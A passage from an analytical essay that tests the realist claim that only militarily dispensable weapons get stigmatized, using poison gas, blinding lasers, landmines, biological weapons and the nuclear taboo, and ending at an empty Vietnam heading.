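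Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's proposal to study how taboos give way. Drawing on psychological research on trade-offs, he argues that a taboo restrains a person less when it conflicts with another norm. A general who believes he owes it to his soldiers to spare their lives may come to see using the forbidden weapon as a tragic choice rather than an unthinkable one. On this account, a taboo can fail while people still believe in it, and it is most likely to fail when breaking it would save many lives.

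The war ended before anyone had to decide whether to use gas. Price asks whether the United States would have used it had the island fighting lasted another year or two, and he credits the taboo's survival partly to luck. The Pacific case weakens the strong version, since a valuable weapon went unused for a time partly because of moral aversion at the top. It doesn't clearly refute that version, because the aversion was largely one man's. The case also supports the weak version, because restraint eroded as the expected benefit grew.

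Iraq used gas when it was useful. After Saddam Hussein's invasion of Iran in 1980 bogged down, his army used chemical weapons to stop Iranian mass infantry attacks and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Many Iranian soldiers lacked rifles, let alone protective suits. Devereaux sees this as an example of his theory, since Iraq could buy modern weapons but not the competence to fight without gas.

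Price and Tannenwald find traces of the taboo even in Iraq's use of gas against Iran. Iraq did not admit it until the last year of the war, and then it said it supported the general rule against such weapons and was only defending its territory. It never argued that gas was a humane weapon, as the American senator David Reed had in the debates over the Geneva Protocol. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that there were different views on this: "You are living on a civilized continent." Italy had made a similar excuse in Ethiopia, claiming the Ethiopians were not a civilized nation.

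These excuses suggest that governments knew they were violating a standard that others took seriously. The standard did not stop the gas attacks, however, and the penalty was light because the Reagan administration played the matter down. The Syrian government's later use of gas fits Devereaux's pattern of a weak army attacking unprotected people, but it provoked an international reaction that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

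Governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention within five years of the end of the Iran–Iraq war, in which gas had proved useful to one side, so they were not banning a useless weapon. The great powers may still have joined because they could do without it themselves and preferred that weaker states not have it.

### Did the stigma make gas useless?

Realists argue that gas became stigmatized and armies gave it up because it offered them little. But the stigma could also have made gas less useful. If a treaty and public disgust make gas a disreputable specialty, ambitious officers avoid it and governments spend their money elsewhere. Factories produce few shells, and troops seldom train with them. When war comes, commanders find that their gas units are not ready and decide that gas is not worth the trouble. A historian looking back will conclude that the ban succeeded because gas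 was of little use, although the stigma caused much of that low usefulness.

There is some direct evidence of this. Price cites a German account, published by the US Army's Chemical Corps, which holds that international legal restraints were partly responsible for the low priority of gas in German war production. That is a cause in addition to the shortages Legro describes. Price and Tannenwald accept that moral and legal objections may not have been central when the decision was made, but they argue that the objections had already kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. On their reading, the unreadiness that historians list as a separate cause of non-use was partly a result of the taboo.

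Price argues that most new weapons have serious faults, and that armies improve them over the years, learn when to use them and combine them with other arms. He thinks the taboo "forestalled" this development for gas. Tanks and aircraft were also crude in 1916, and we don't judge their value by what they could do then.

Non-use also feeds the stigma by keeping a weapon unfamiliar. Civilians became used to the idea of conventional bombing because they lived through so much of it. They had little experience of gas, so it kept the strangeness of a new weapon and the special fear that goes with it. The fact that Hitler had not used gas on the battlefield also became an argument against it. When American senators discussed Iraq's attacks, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible if even Hitler had refrained from using it, though nobody present knew why he had.

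The First World War is the best test of whether stigma made gas useless, because the stigma was then at its weakest. For three years the most advanced industrial states developed gas as hard as they could and used it in enormous quantities, yet Devereaux finds that it did no better than the same weight of high explosive. The Cold War is another test, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept stockpiles and continued research for decades. Soviet planners assigned gas a role when tactical nuclear weapons were not available, but both countries gradually lost interest. Devereaux thinks Israel went through the same cycle on a smaller scale.

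Price and Tannenwald partly concede the point, writing that gas is more susceptible to defensive measures than any other recent innovation in offensive warfare. A cheap mask protects its wearer whether or not gas is stigmatized. But the Cold War research took place under a stigma already half a century old, and by then nuclear weapons were available for anything that conventional arms could not do. The Cold War record therefore shows that gas offered little advantage over its replacements in the 1980s, but it is much weaker evidence about 1925.

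Opinions from before the stigma hardened might settle whether gas was useful, but they are hard to interpret. The experts at Washington in 1921 thought gas should remain a legitimate weapon, which suggests they saw some value in it. But Price's account of the lobbying shows that officers in the gas services had a career interest in overstating that value.

Limited usefulness and stigma probably both played a part. Masks and the demands of mobile warfare made gas only modestly useful to strong armies, and stigma kept those armies from finding out how much more useful they could make it. This fits the weak version well, since it is easier to treat giving up a weapon as a moral matter when the sacrifice is small. It fits the strong version only if "little value" means little value to the great powers, because weaker armies have repeatedly found gas worth using.

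### The lasers that existed in 1995

Campaigners for the ban on blinding lasers acted when the weapons were about to leave the laboratory, so they did not have to argue against wartime experience with them. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can injure eyes by accident. The new devices, by contrast, targeted optical instruments and, in some cases, the people looking through them.

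Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported research programmes in eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million. It had at least five weapons in prototype, two of which it had sent to the Gulf War but not used. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers mounted on an M-16 rifle. The US Army said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. The Army planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

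The Chinese company Norinco was more candid about its ZM-87. Its sales leaflet listed one of the main uses as "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, with a range of two to three kilometres for direct eye injury and ten kilometres for temporary flash blindness.

Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews inside the American programmes that blinding lasers had very limited military value. Smart weapons could already destroy targets at longer range, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had a reason to find the weapons dispensable, but Pentagon officials said much the same. Secretary of Defense William Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and one of his deputies said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

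The Marine Corps, however, ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, mainly because it feared that enemies would soon have such weapons. The Marines therefore saw some value in lasers, but no service treated them as essential.

### What the protocol bans and what it allows

Sweden and Switzerland first proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people in 1986. Most governments regarded the idea as science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and then campaigned for a treaty. The cover of the ICRC's 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, linking the new weapon to an old stigma.

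In January 1995 the United States was the only country in the preparatory talks that opposed any new protocol. Members of Congress wrote to the administration, Human Rights Watch published details of the secretive American programmes, and the Pentagon reviewed its policy. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty against them.

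The wording made the two decisions compatible. "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The phrase does not cover a laser that attacks gunsights and binoculars, even though binoculars concentrate the beam on the user's retina. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had drafted its statement to protect all its existing programmes.

Negotiators in Vienna adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 as an addition to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They kept much of the American wording but strengthened it at the ICRC's urging. The ban now covered lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions," so that a state could not avoid it by giving the weapon a second purpose.

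Other proposals failed, including the ICRC's flat rule against blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, so the final text obliges states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding. Ten governments also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol therefore bans use and transfer but not manufacture. It also excuses blindness that results incidentally from the legitimate use of lasers, including lasers directed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot cover a beam aimed at a person with binoculars, because the binoculars would be left intact and the blinding would be deliberate.

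Armies also kept dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily, as a substitute for permanently blinding ones. American forces used them in Iraq. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof writes that dazzlers can often achieve the same military objective. But some specialists told Human Rights Watch and the ICRC that no laser is certain only to dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at long range may blind at short range.

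### A poor precedent for stronger weapons

Crootof was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), which offered the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. She thought the laser ban worked because almost everything favoured it. Governments knew what they were giving up, the rule was narrow, and they had other ways to do the same job. The treaty still lets them use lasers to kill, which she calls "morally bizarre." Autonomous weapons, by contrast, were already in use, were hard to define, and had no real substitute where a person could not survive or react fast enough. Her study and Watts's together suggested twelve conditions for a successful ban, and she found that only one, an active public campaign, clearly favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons.

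Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare," but replied that the revolutionary character of autonomous weapons made a ban more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but Crootof doubted whether states would accept one. Her argument applies at least as strongly to any technology that promises more than autonomous weapons do.

The delegates heard that blinding lasers would spread as well as that they were useless, which complicates the strong version of the realist claim. The ICRC told them that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts expected the advanced countries to keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon, and that reasoning does not depend on the weapon being useless.

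The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC's announcement, *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998), noted that states had last outlawed a weapon before its deployment in 1868, when they banned exploding bullets. In 2015 Crootof reported that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch suggested that stigma may have restrained even states that had not joined.

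The treaty framework is still active, and in November 2026 the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the convention's seventh review conference. Compliance in 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish because the protocol provides for no inspections. It also permits manufacture, so a state could stockpile blinding lasers without breaking it. Armies that can dazzle or shoot an enemy have had little reason to break the ban, with or without a stigma.

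## Have states given up weapons they thought valuable?

Realists can easily explain the bans on poison gas and blinding lasers, because strong armies could do without these weapons. The harder question is whether governments have ever given up a weapon they wanted to keep. Scharre and Lamberth collected 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and judged whether each one succeeded. Most of the rules held, at least for a time, but few required a government to give up anything it valued highly.

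### Forty-four attempts to limit weapons

Scharre and Lamberth's table gives the date, legal form, motive and outcome of each attempt, but not how much anyone wanted the weapon. The counts below therefore rely on judgements about how much governments and armed forces seem to have valued each weapon at the time, and how much the rule took away from them. A ban on weapons on the moon, for instance, took away little, however valuable the same weapons were on earth. The counts exclude three ancient rules because nobody knows whether anyone obeyed them, which leaves 41 attempts.

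| Value at the time | Rule held | Held in part or for a time | Failed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 7 | 4 | Crossbows, warship tonnage, landmines |
| Unproven or disputed | 8 | 2 | 2 | Gas, biological weapons, missile defences |
| Low | 12 | 0 | 0 | Saw-backed bayonets, blinding lasers, weapons on the moon |

All 12 rules against weapons or practices of little value held, including those against poison, bullets that leave fragments X-rays can't detect, and placing weapons where nobody had much reason to put them, such as Antarctica and the seabed. Only six of the 17 rules on highly valued weapons or practices held throughout. The interwar rules against sinking merchant ships without warning and bombing civilians collapsed in the Second World War. The weak version of the realist claim predicts roughly this pattern.

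Some entries could go in another row. Expanding bullets count as disputed because Britain called them essential and Germany did not want them. Blinding lasers count as low because the Pentagon saw no need for them, although Scharre and Lamberth think they undoubtedly have military value. Missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and the neutron bomb count as disputed. If all three were counted as highly valuable, eight of 20 valuable things would have stayed under control, rather than six of 17, which changes little. Outcomes are also a matter of degree, and a rule that Scharre and Lamberth call "generally successful, with some exceptions" counts as having held. A weapon is also easier to call dispensable after states have done without it for fifty years, so the bottom row may look more uniform than it should.

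Realists have to explain the six successes in the top row. Three are limits on nuclear arms, covering tests, the spread of the weapons and the number of American and Soviet launchers. All three let the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The other three cover landmines, cluster munitions and firearms in Tokugawa Japan. Scharre and Lamberth give the Japanese motive as political control. They list protecting civilians as the sole motive only for landmines and cluster munitions, so these two are the most likely counterexamples to the strong version.

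### The weapons nobody tried to ban

A list of attempts at arms control leaves out every military technology that nobody tried to limit, such as the machine gun and radar. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception, and that states mostly compete in military technology without limits. A full inventory of useful weapons would therefore add many cases in which restraint never began, most of them in the top row. The gap between valuable and worthless weapons would then be wider than the counts suggest.

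Restraint without a treaty is harder to assess. Armies often drop poor weapons without one, and historians don't usually call that restraint. A government may also quietly decide not to build a weapon that would have worked. Scharre and Lamberth found only three cases of restraint without any explicit agreement: the saw-backed bayonet, the neutron bomb and anti-satellite weapons. Others may have left no public record.

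Because of these gaps, the table cannot show whether the weak version is true. Whether any entry refutes the strong version depends on whether governments valued the weapon, whether stigma or fear of retaliation in kind restrained them, and whether they kept to the rule when it began to harm their interests.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese lords adopted matchlock guns in the mid-1500s, at about the same time as other armies. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. In 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu ended a long period of civil war and founded a dynasty of shoguns, military rulers who governed for more than 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth call the gun restrictions that followed one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever.

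Japan's shoguns restricted gun production but never outlawed guns. In 1607 they ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, Nagahama, and required government approval for every order. They approved almost no orders except their own. From 1609 they paid the gunsmiths a salary even if the gunsmiths made nothing, and some gunsmiths took up sword-making because they lacked work. In the 1600s and 1700s the government bought 250 to 300 small guns every other year. At that rate, a century's output would have armed about 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai.

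Noel Perrin, whose book *Giving Up the Gun* made Japan's turn away from firearms famous, describes a warrior class that revered the sword and had reason to dislike a foreign weapon. That attitude resembles a stigma, but Scharre and Lamberth think politics mattered more. Japan was an island with weak neighbours, and apart from a brief rebellion in 1637 it had no serious internal wars. The gun had been valuable in the 1590s, but under the shoguns there were almost no battles in which to use it. Nor did Japan fear reciprocity, because it had no rival who might have armed in reply.

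The policy ended soon after a strong enemy appeared. When the American naval officer Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, the cannon defending the coast were more than 200 years old and fired six- to eight-pound shot, while Perry's fired 64-pound shot. The shogunate fell in 1867, and by the end of the century its successors had made Japan a military power on a par with the Europeans.

European rulers, who did have enemies nearby, gave up such restrictions much sooner. In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun, but in 1543, when he went to war with France, he allowed guns to every male aged 16 or over. The medieval Church had also tried to restrict the crossbow, which popes condemned in 1097 and again in 1139, at least for use against Christians. Contemporaries called it diabolical, and artists painted demons holding it. Scharre and Lamberth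 suspect that the nobility mostly resented that a barely trained commoner could use it to kill a knight. But the crossbow was very useful, and rulers hired crossbowmen despite the stigma. Within a few decades of the second decree, it was in widespread use.

People came to see the crossbow as wicked even though it was valuable, so the strong version is false as a claim about opinion. It could still be true as a claim about what rulers do, because neither the crossbow nor the Japanese gun contradicts it.

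### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteriological weapons along with gas. In November 1969, after a quarter-century of American work on such weapons, President Richard Nixon renounced them altogether and ordered the stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He argued that their effects were unpredictable and might be impossible to control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned their development, production and stockpiling internationally.

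American officials had valued biological weapons enough to pay for them for decades, but the United States also had nuclear weapons, which were as destructive and more predictable. Biological weapons would have added little to that arsenal but might have added a lot to that of a state too poor to afford nuclear weapons, so a worldwide ban suited Washington. A realist can therefore explain the renunciation without mentioning morality. Still, governments had condemned poison for thousands of years, and Scharre and Lamberth think this made the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons easier to reach.

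The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was building a second generation of biological weapons in a massive, highly secret programme that continued into the 1990s. The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders plainly thought biological weapons were worth having, and neither the treaty nor the stigma stopped them. Moscow cheated in peacetime because it could do so in secret, whereas realists expect states to defect mainly in war. The stigma may have helped make secrecy necessary, since by then no major power openly claimed a right to such weapons, and admitting to them would have hurt the Soviet Union.

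States have kept the norm against using biological weapons better than the ban on having them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Resistance is Not Futile* (2013), cites a study by James Morrow of how well states have kept the treaties on the conduct of war. They complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, ahead of those on bombing, prisoners and civilians. Part of the reason may be that commanders seldom want a weapon that takes days to work and could infect their own troops.

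### Missile defences, neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited several weapons that one or both could have built in quantity. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each accepted tight limits on interceptors that could shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that a country with good defenses might be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop the weakened reply, and that its rival would then build more missiles to get through. Each government could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

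Nobody thought it disgraceful to own a missile defence, and it would be hard to persuade people that protecting a city from nuclear attack is immoral. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty depended on reciprocity. It also depended on having only two parties, which Scharre and Lamberth regard as a major reason why so many Cold War agreements worked. In 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw, citing the danger of long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran, and the treaty ended the next year. The restraint had lasted thirty years, until one side's need for the weapon grew, as realists would expect of an agreement without a stigma behind it.

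Stigma played a larger part in the case of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and damages buildings less than other nuclear warheads do. In the late 1970s the United States planned to deploy it in Europe, where NATO feared a Soviet tank attack, but halted the deployment after a public outcry. Scharre and Lamberth classify the case as tacit cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, but by their own account public opposition stopped the deployment, not an understanding between the two countries.

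The neutron bomb is an unusual case in which ordinary people found one nuclear weapon more repugnant than others that would have killed more people. It is weak evidence against the realists, though, because NATO already had thousands of other nuclear weapons in Europe and the new one would have been only a modest improvement. The stigma also did more to prevent deployment than production. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered neutron warheads built but kept them in the United States. France and China tested the weapon in the 1980s, and India has said that it could make one. No country has openly built large numbers.

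Both superpowers also showed they could destroy satellites, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without signing any agreement. Each depended on satellites to watch the other's missiles, so starting a war in space would have risked blinding both. Several countries have since blown up satellites in tests, though none has deployed such weapons widely. Scharre and Lamberth think this restraint is under threat now that more than two powers are involved.

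A moral objection to anti-satellite tests has begun to form, because a single test can leave thousands of pieces of debris in orbit for years. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests with ground-launched missiles, and said it wanted this to become an international norm. The pledge covers only these tests, so a state could follow it and still own the missiles.

These three cases suggest that states can limit useful weapons without thinking them wrong, which is consistent with Mearsheimer's realism. The Cold War agreements are therefore weak evidence against the claim that decisive weapons resist stigma, but they show that a weapon's high value alone does not rule out restraint.

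### How landmines and cluster munitions became disreputable

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. Mines are attractive to small countries with long borders because a few soldiers can use them to slow a much larger force. But a mine will explode under a child as well as a soldier, and it stays in the ground after the war. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A cluster munition scatters small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. Scharre and Lamberth report that many common types fail 5 to 15 percent of the time, or more often.

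Governments first tried to regulate mines rather than ban them. A 1980 protocol required armies to mark minefields or keep them away from towns, and many armies ignored it. When the parties met again in 1995, only 14 states wanted a ban, and the forum could adopt nothing without consensus. An American and a German charity had begun working together in 1991, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines started the next year with six member groups. In October 1996 the Canadian government invited other states to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a ban, whether or not the great powers agreed. In December 1997, 122 states did. Many of the same groups then campaigned against cluster munitions, and 94 states signed a convention against them in Oslo in 2008.

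The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions both contain the promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters put the exceptions in the definitions because they understood that a total ban stigmatizes a weapon better than a complicated one. The landmine treaty still allows mines meant for vehicles, even when these carry devices that can kill a person who tampers with them. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy enough, can find its own target and can disable itself. Australia made sure that this exemption covered an artillery shell it wanted to keep. Governments therefore gave up less than the promise implies and kept some weapons they valued, as realists expect.

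Three big military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines. The United States argued that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many of the states that did join may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway.

Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty even though Finns overwhelmingly believed that their defence doctrine depended on mines and neighbouring Russia refused to join, according to Majamaa's *A Small Sacrifice for Security* (2017). Reciprocity cannot explain the decision, because the treaty binds each member whatever its neighbours do. Majamaa attributes it to a broader idea of security, in which a small country's vital interests include a strong and cohesive international community.

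Finland comes closer than any other case in the table to refuting the strong version. Its government thought mines were useful but gave them up because so many other countries considered them unacceptable, even though its most likely enemy had made no promise of restraint. But this is evidence that Finland deferred to a stigma held by others. If many Finns still thought mines were a sensible way to defend a border, as Majamaa's account suggests, their government gave them up without fully sharing the judgement behind the stigma.

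The treaties also seem to have affected governments that never signed. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, a review from about 2018 for the think tank's nuclear network, found that 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made landmines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that once made cluster munitions, including Argentina, which had not joined the ban. In 2014 the United States limited its use of landmines to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Carpenter argues that the treaties stigmatized the weapons, which gave campaigners a way to pressure outsiders. CSIS cautions that it is difficult to prove that a ban caused the changes that followed it.

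### The return of the landmine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 seriously tested the stigma against landmines. Ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so all five states had left by 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

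All five withdrawing states cited the threat from Russia. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that the government had assessed its defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment", and that Finland remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian objectives. The government thus kept the moral language but weighed the advantages and drawbacks of landmines as it would for other weapons, so landmines had been stigmatised in Finland but not taboo.

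Anna Savolainen of the Swedish Defence Research Agency examined Finland's change of course on mines in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From expendable to indispensable?"), which the agency published in November 2026. She points to political shifts in the United States and Finland, and to Finland's population and economy, but mainly to Finnish officials revising their view of Russian strategy and tactics after watching the war in Ukraine. This closely fits the realist argument, since Finland abandoned the ban after the war made mines seem more valuable.

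Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave, also citing the danger from Russia. Other governments may also rearm. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported new threats of states buying cluster munitions and of the weapons spreading. The disarmament community met in Laos that year to discuss them. Laos has reported that unexploded bombs make 37 percent of its farmable land unsafe, half a century after the American bombing ended.

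Ukraine was in a more awkward position. To prevent wartime defection, the Ottawa Treaty's drafters included a rule that a state still at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, and Ukraine had not. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025. UN News (2025) also cites indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appear to have dropped.

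The United States never joined the treaty, but it has moved in the same direction. Until 2024 it had behaved much like a member, making no new mines and using them only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. In late 2024 the Biden administration sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines as an exception to its own policy. Abramson reports that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy on 2 December 2025, allowing American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and commanders in the field to decide where.

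Landmines give realists an example they had lacked of an established stigma that faded once the weapon became more useful, at least among states that feel threatened by Russia. They also support the weak version's prediction that a stigma is harder to maintain as a weapon's value rises. The stigma had lasted more than 25 years, long enough for a generation of officers to train without mines.

Most governments have nevertheless stayed in the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on that year's Landmine Monitor, puts the membership at 162, down from 166 before the exits, because five states left and Lebanon joined. A realist would answer that most of these members do not expect an invasion and give up little by staying. But Norway also borders Russia and has remained a member, so proximity to Russia alone does not settle the matter.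 Sweden still interprets the treaty strictly, which Savolainen expects to cause difficulties for Swedish and Finnish troops fighting side by side.

The departures also drew criticism, but it was mild. At the Geneva meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" in their final report and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. The five states that left appear to have lost little by leaving, and their NATO allies had an interest in not punishing them. This is what Link and Phelan's account of stigma would predict, since it holds that condemnation works only when the people condemning have power.

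More states are laying mines than when CSIS made its count, which found that only Myanmar and North Korea had done so in the previous year. The 2026 Landmine Monitor adds Russia, Ukraine and Iran. It recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. Most of the increase in casualties came from Myanmar and Syria, so it is not yet evidence of the effects of the European withdrawals.

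Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make mines again. Finland began its programme as soon as it was free to, and the first models should be ready in 2027 (Euromaidan Press, *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*). By October 2026 the plan had grown to a million mines (Newdick 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). That month a campaign group wrote to the UN Secretary-General, European Union officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases (Perttula 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*). Campaigners won the ban in the 1990s with the same kind of pressure, but the governments they are now addressing have watched a neighbour fight an invasion in which both sides use mines.

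## Do nuclear weapons show that a decisive weapon can be stigmatized?

Landmines are useful, but nobody expects them to win a war. The atomic bomb is the nearest thing to a decisive weapon that any state has built, so the taboo on using it is the most serious challenge to the realist claim. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) examined four wars in which the United States had the bomb and its enemy could not retaliate with one: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam, and Iraq in 1991. She searched the records for what she calls "taboo talk." If only material considerations mattered, American officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo also mattered, some of them would have treated other people's revulsion as a reason not to use the bomb, or objected that using it was simply wrong. She thinks the whole pattern cannot be explained without the taboo,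 though she does not claim it was the only reason for non-use, or even most of the reason.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The atomic bomb carried no special stigma when the United States dropped it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bombers had already burned large cities in Europe and Japan, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the new weapon as legitimate as any other explosive. The few officials who had doubts had to make the case against using it. After the war, 80 percent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings.

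For the next four years no other state had the bomb. The United States did not use it against the Soviet Union, even when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and did not attack to stop the Soviets from building their own. This is a poor test of whether a state with a decisive lead will hold back on principle, because the American monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty the next year, and Soviet troops could have marched into Western Europe in response to an attack.

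Scruples still had some influence. In 1948 President Truman told David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Tannenwald argues that Truman's reluctance also slowed American planning for nuclear war, so that the armed forces were not ready to use atomic weapons on a battlefield in 1950. Objections to preventive war are harder to trace to the years of the American nuclear monopoly. General Matthew Ridgway called such a war contrary to America's founding principles, but he wrote this in 1954, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

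### Korea

The United States came close to defeat in Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in November Chinese troops entered the war in large numbers. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten American territory. Truman and his advisers discussed using atomic weapons off and on for a year, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave mostly military reasons against it. They argued that the United States had too few bombs to use any in Asia when it might need them in Europe, that there were few good targets, and that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

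Other officials worried about the bomb's reputation. A State Department officer warned that the world would react quite differently to an atomic strike than to conventional bombing, even if it did no more damage, because people saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster." At a press conference on 30 November 1950, Truman carelessly gave the impression that the United States was actively considering using the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington, and American diplomats heard complaints that the United States was willing to do to Asians what it would not do to Europeans.

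Some of the objections were moral. Dean Rusk, then the State Department's senior official for the Far East, later recalled that destroying China's cities would have left Americans with "the mark of Cain." The air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could break a large dam on the Yalu River, but by Rusk's account Truman refused to use one. But in April 1951 Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority for an atomic strike if the Chinese launched a major air attack from outside the country.

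It is hard to say whether Korea really lacked targets for the bomb. Tannenwald noticed that officers tended to find good targets if they favoured the bomb and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told the American command that there were many large targets but hardly any troops trained to exploit a nuclear strike. Trials that autumn confirmed that it was difficult to find massed enemy soldiers before they moved. As with poison gas between the world wars, aversion to the weapon may have caused some of the unreadiness that commanders then gave as a reason not to use it.

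Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, provides better evidence than Truman because he wanted to use the bomb. By then the stockpile had grown to more than a thousand weapons, including small ones for the battlefield. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that these were "simply another weapon in our arsenal," and he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" surrounding them would have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that, given world opinion, the United States could not use an atomic bomb at that time, a remark that stayed classified until 1996. Eisenhower liked to bluff his enemies, but he had no reason to mislead his own advisers about a constraint he resented.

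The constraint might not have held if the war had continued. In May 1953 the council approved a plan for a major attack on China if peace talks broke down. American forces would first have used mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, and then atomic weapons to kill them in the open. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gave other events time to end the war. The bomb went unused partly because of luck, as gas did in the Pacific in 1945.

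American officials expected this inhibition to fade. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. Tannenwald places his prediction in a long tradition, shared by Alfred Mahan, of believing that armies come to accept every new weapon. That belief turned out to be wrong about the bomb, even though the bomb became cheaper, smaller and more plentiful.

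### Vietnam

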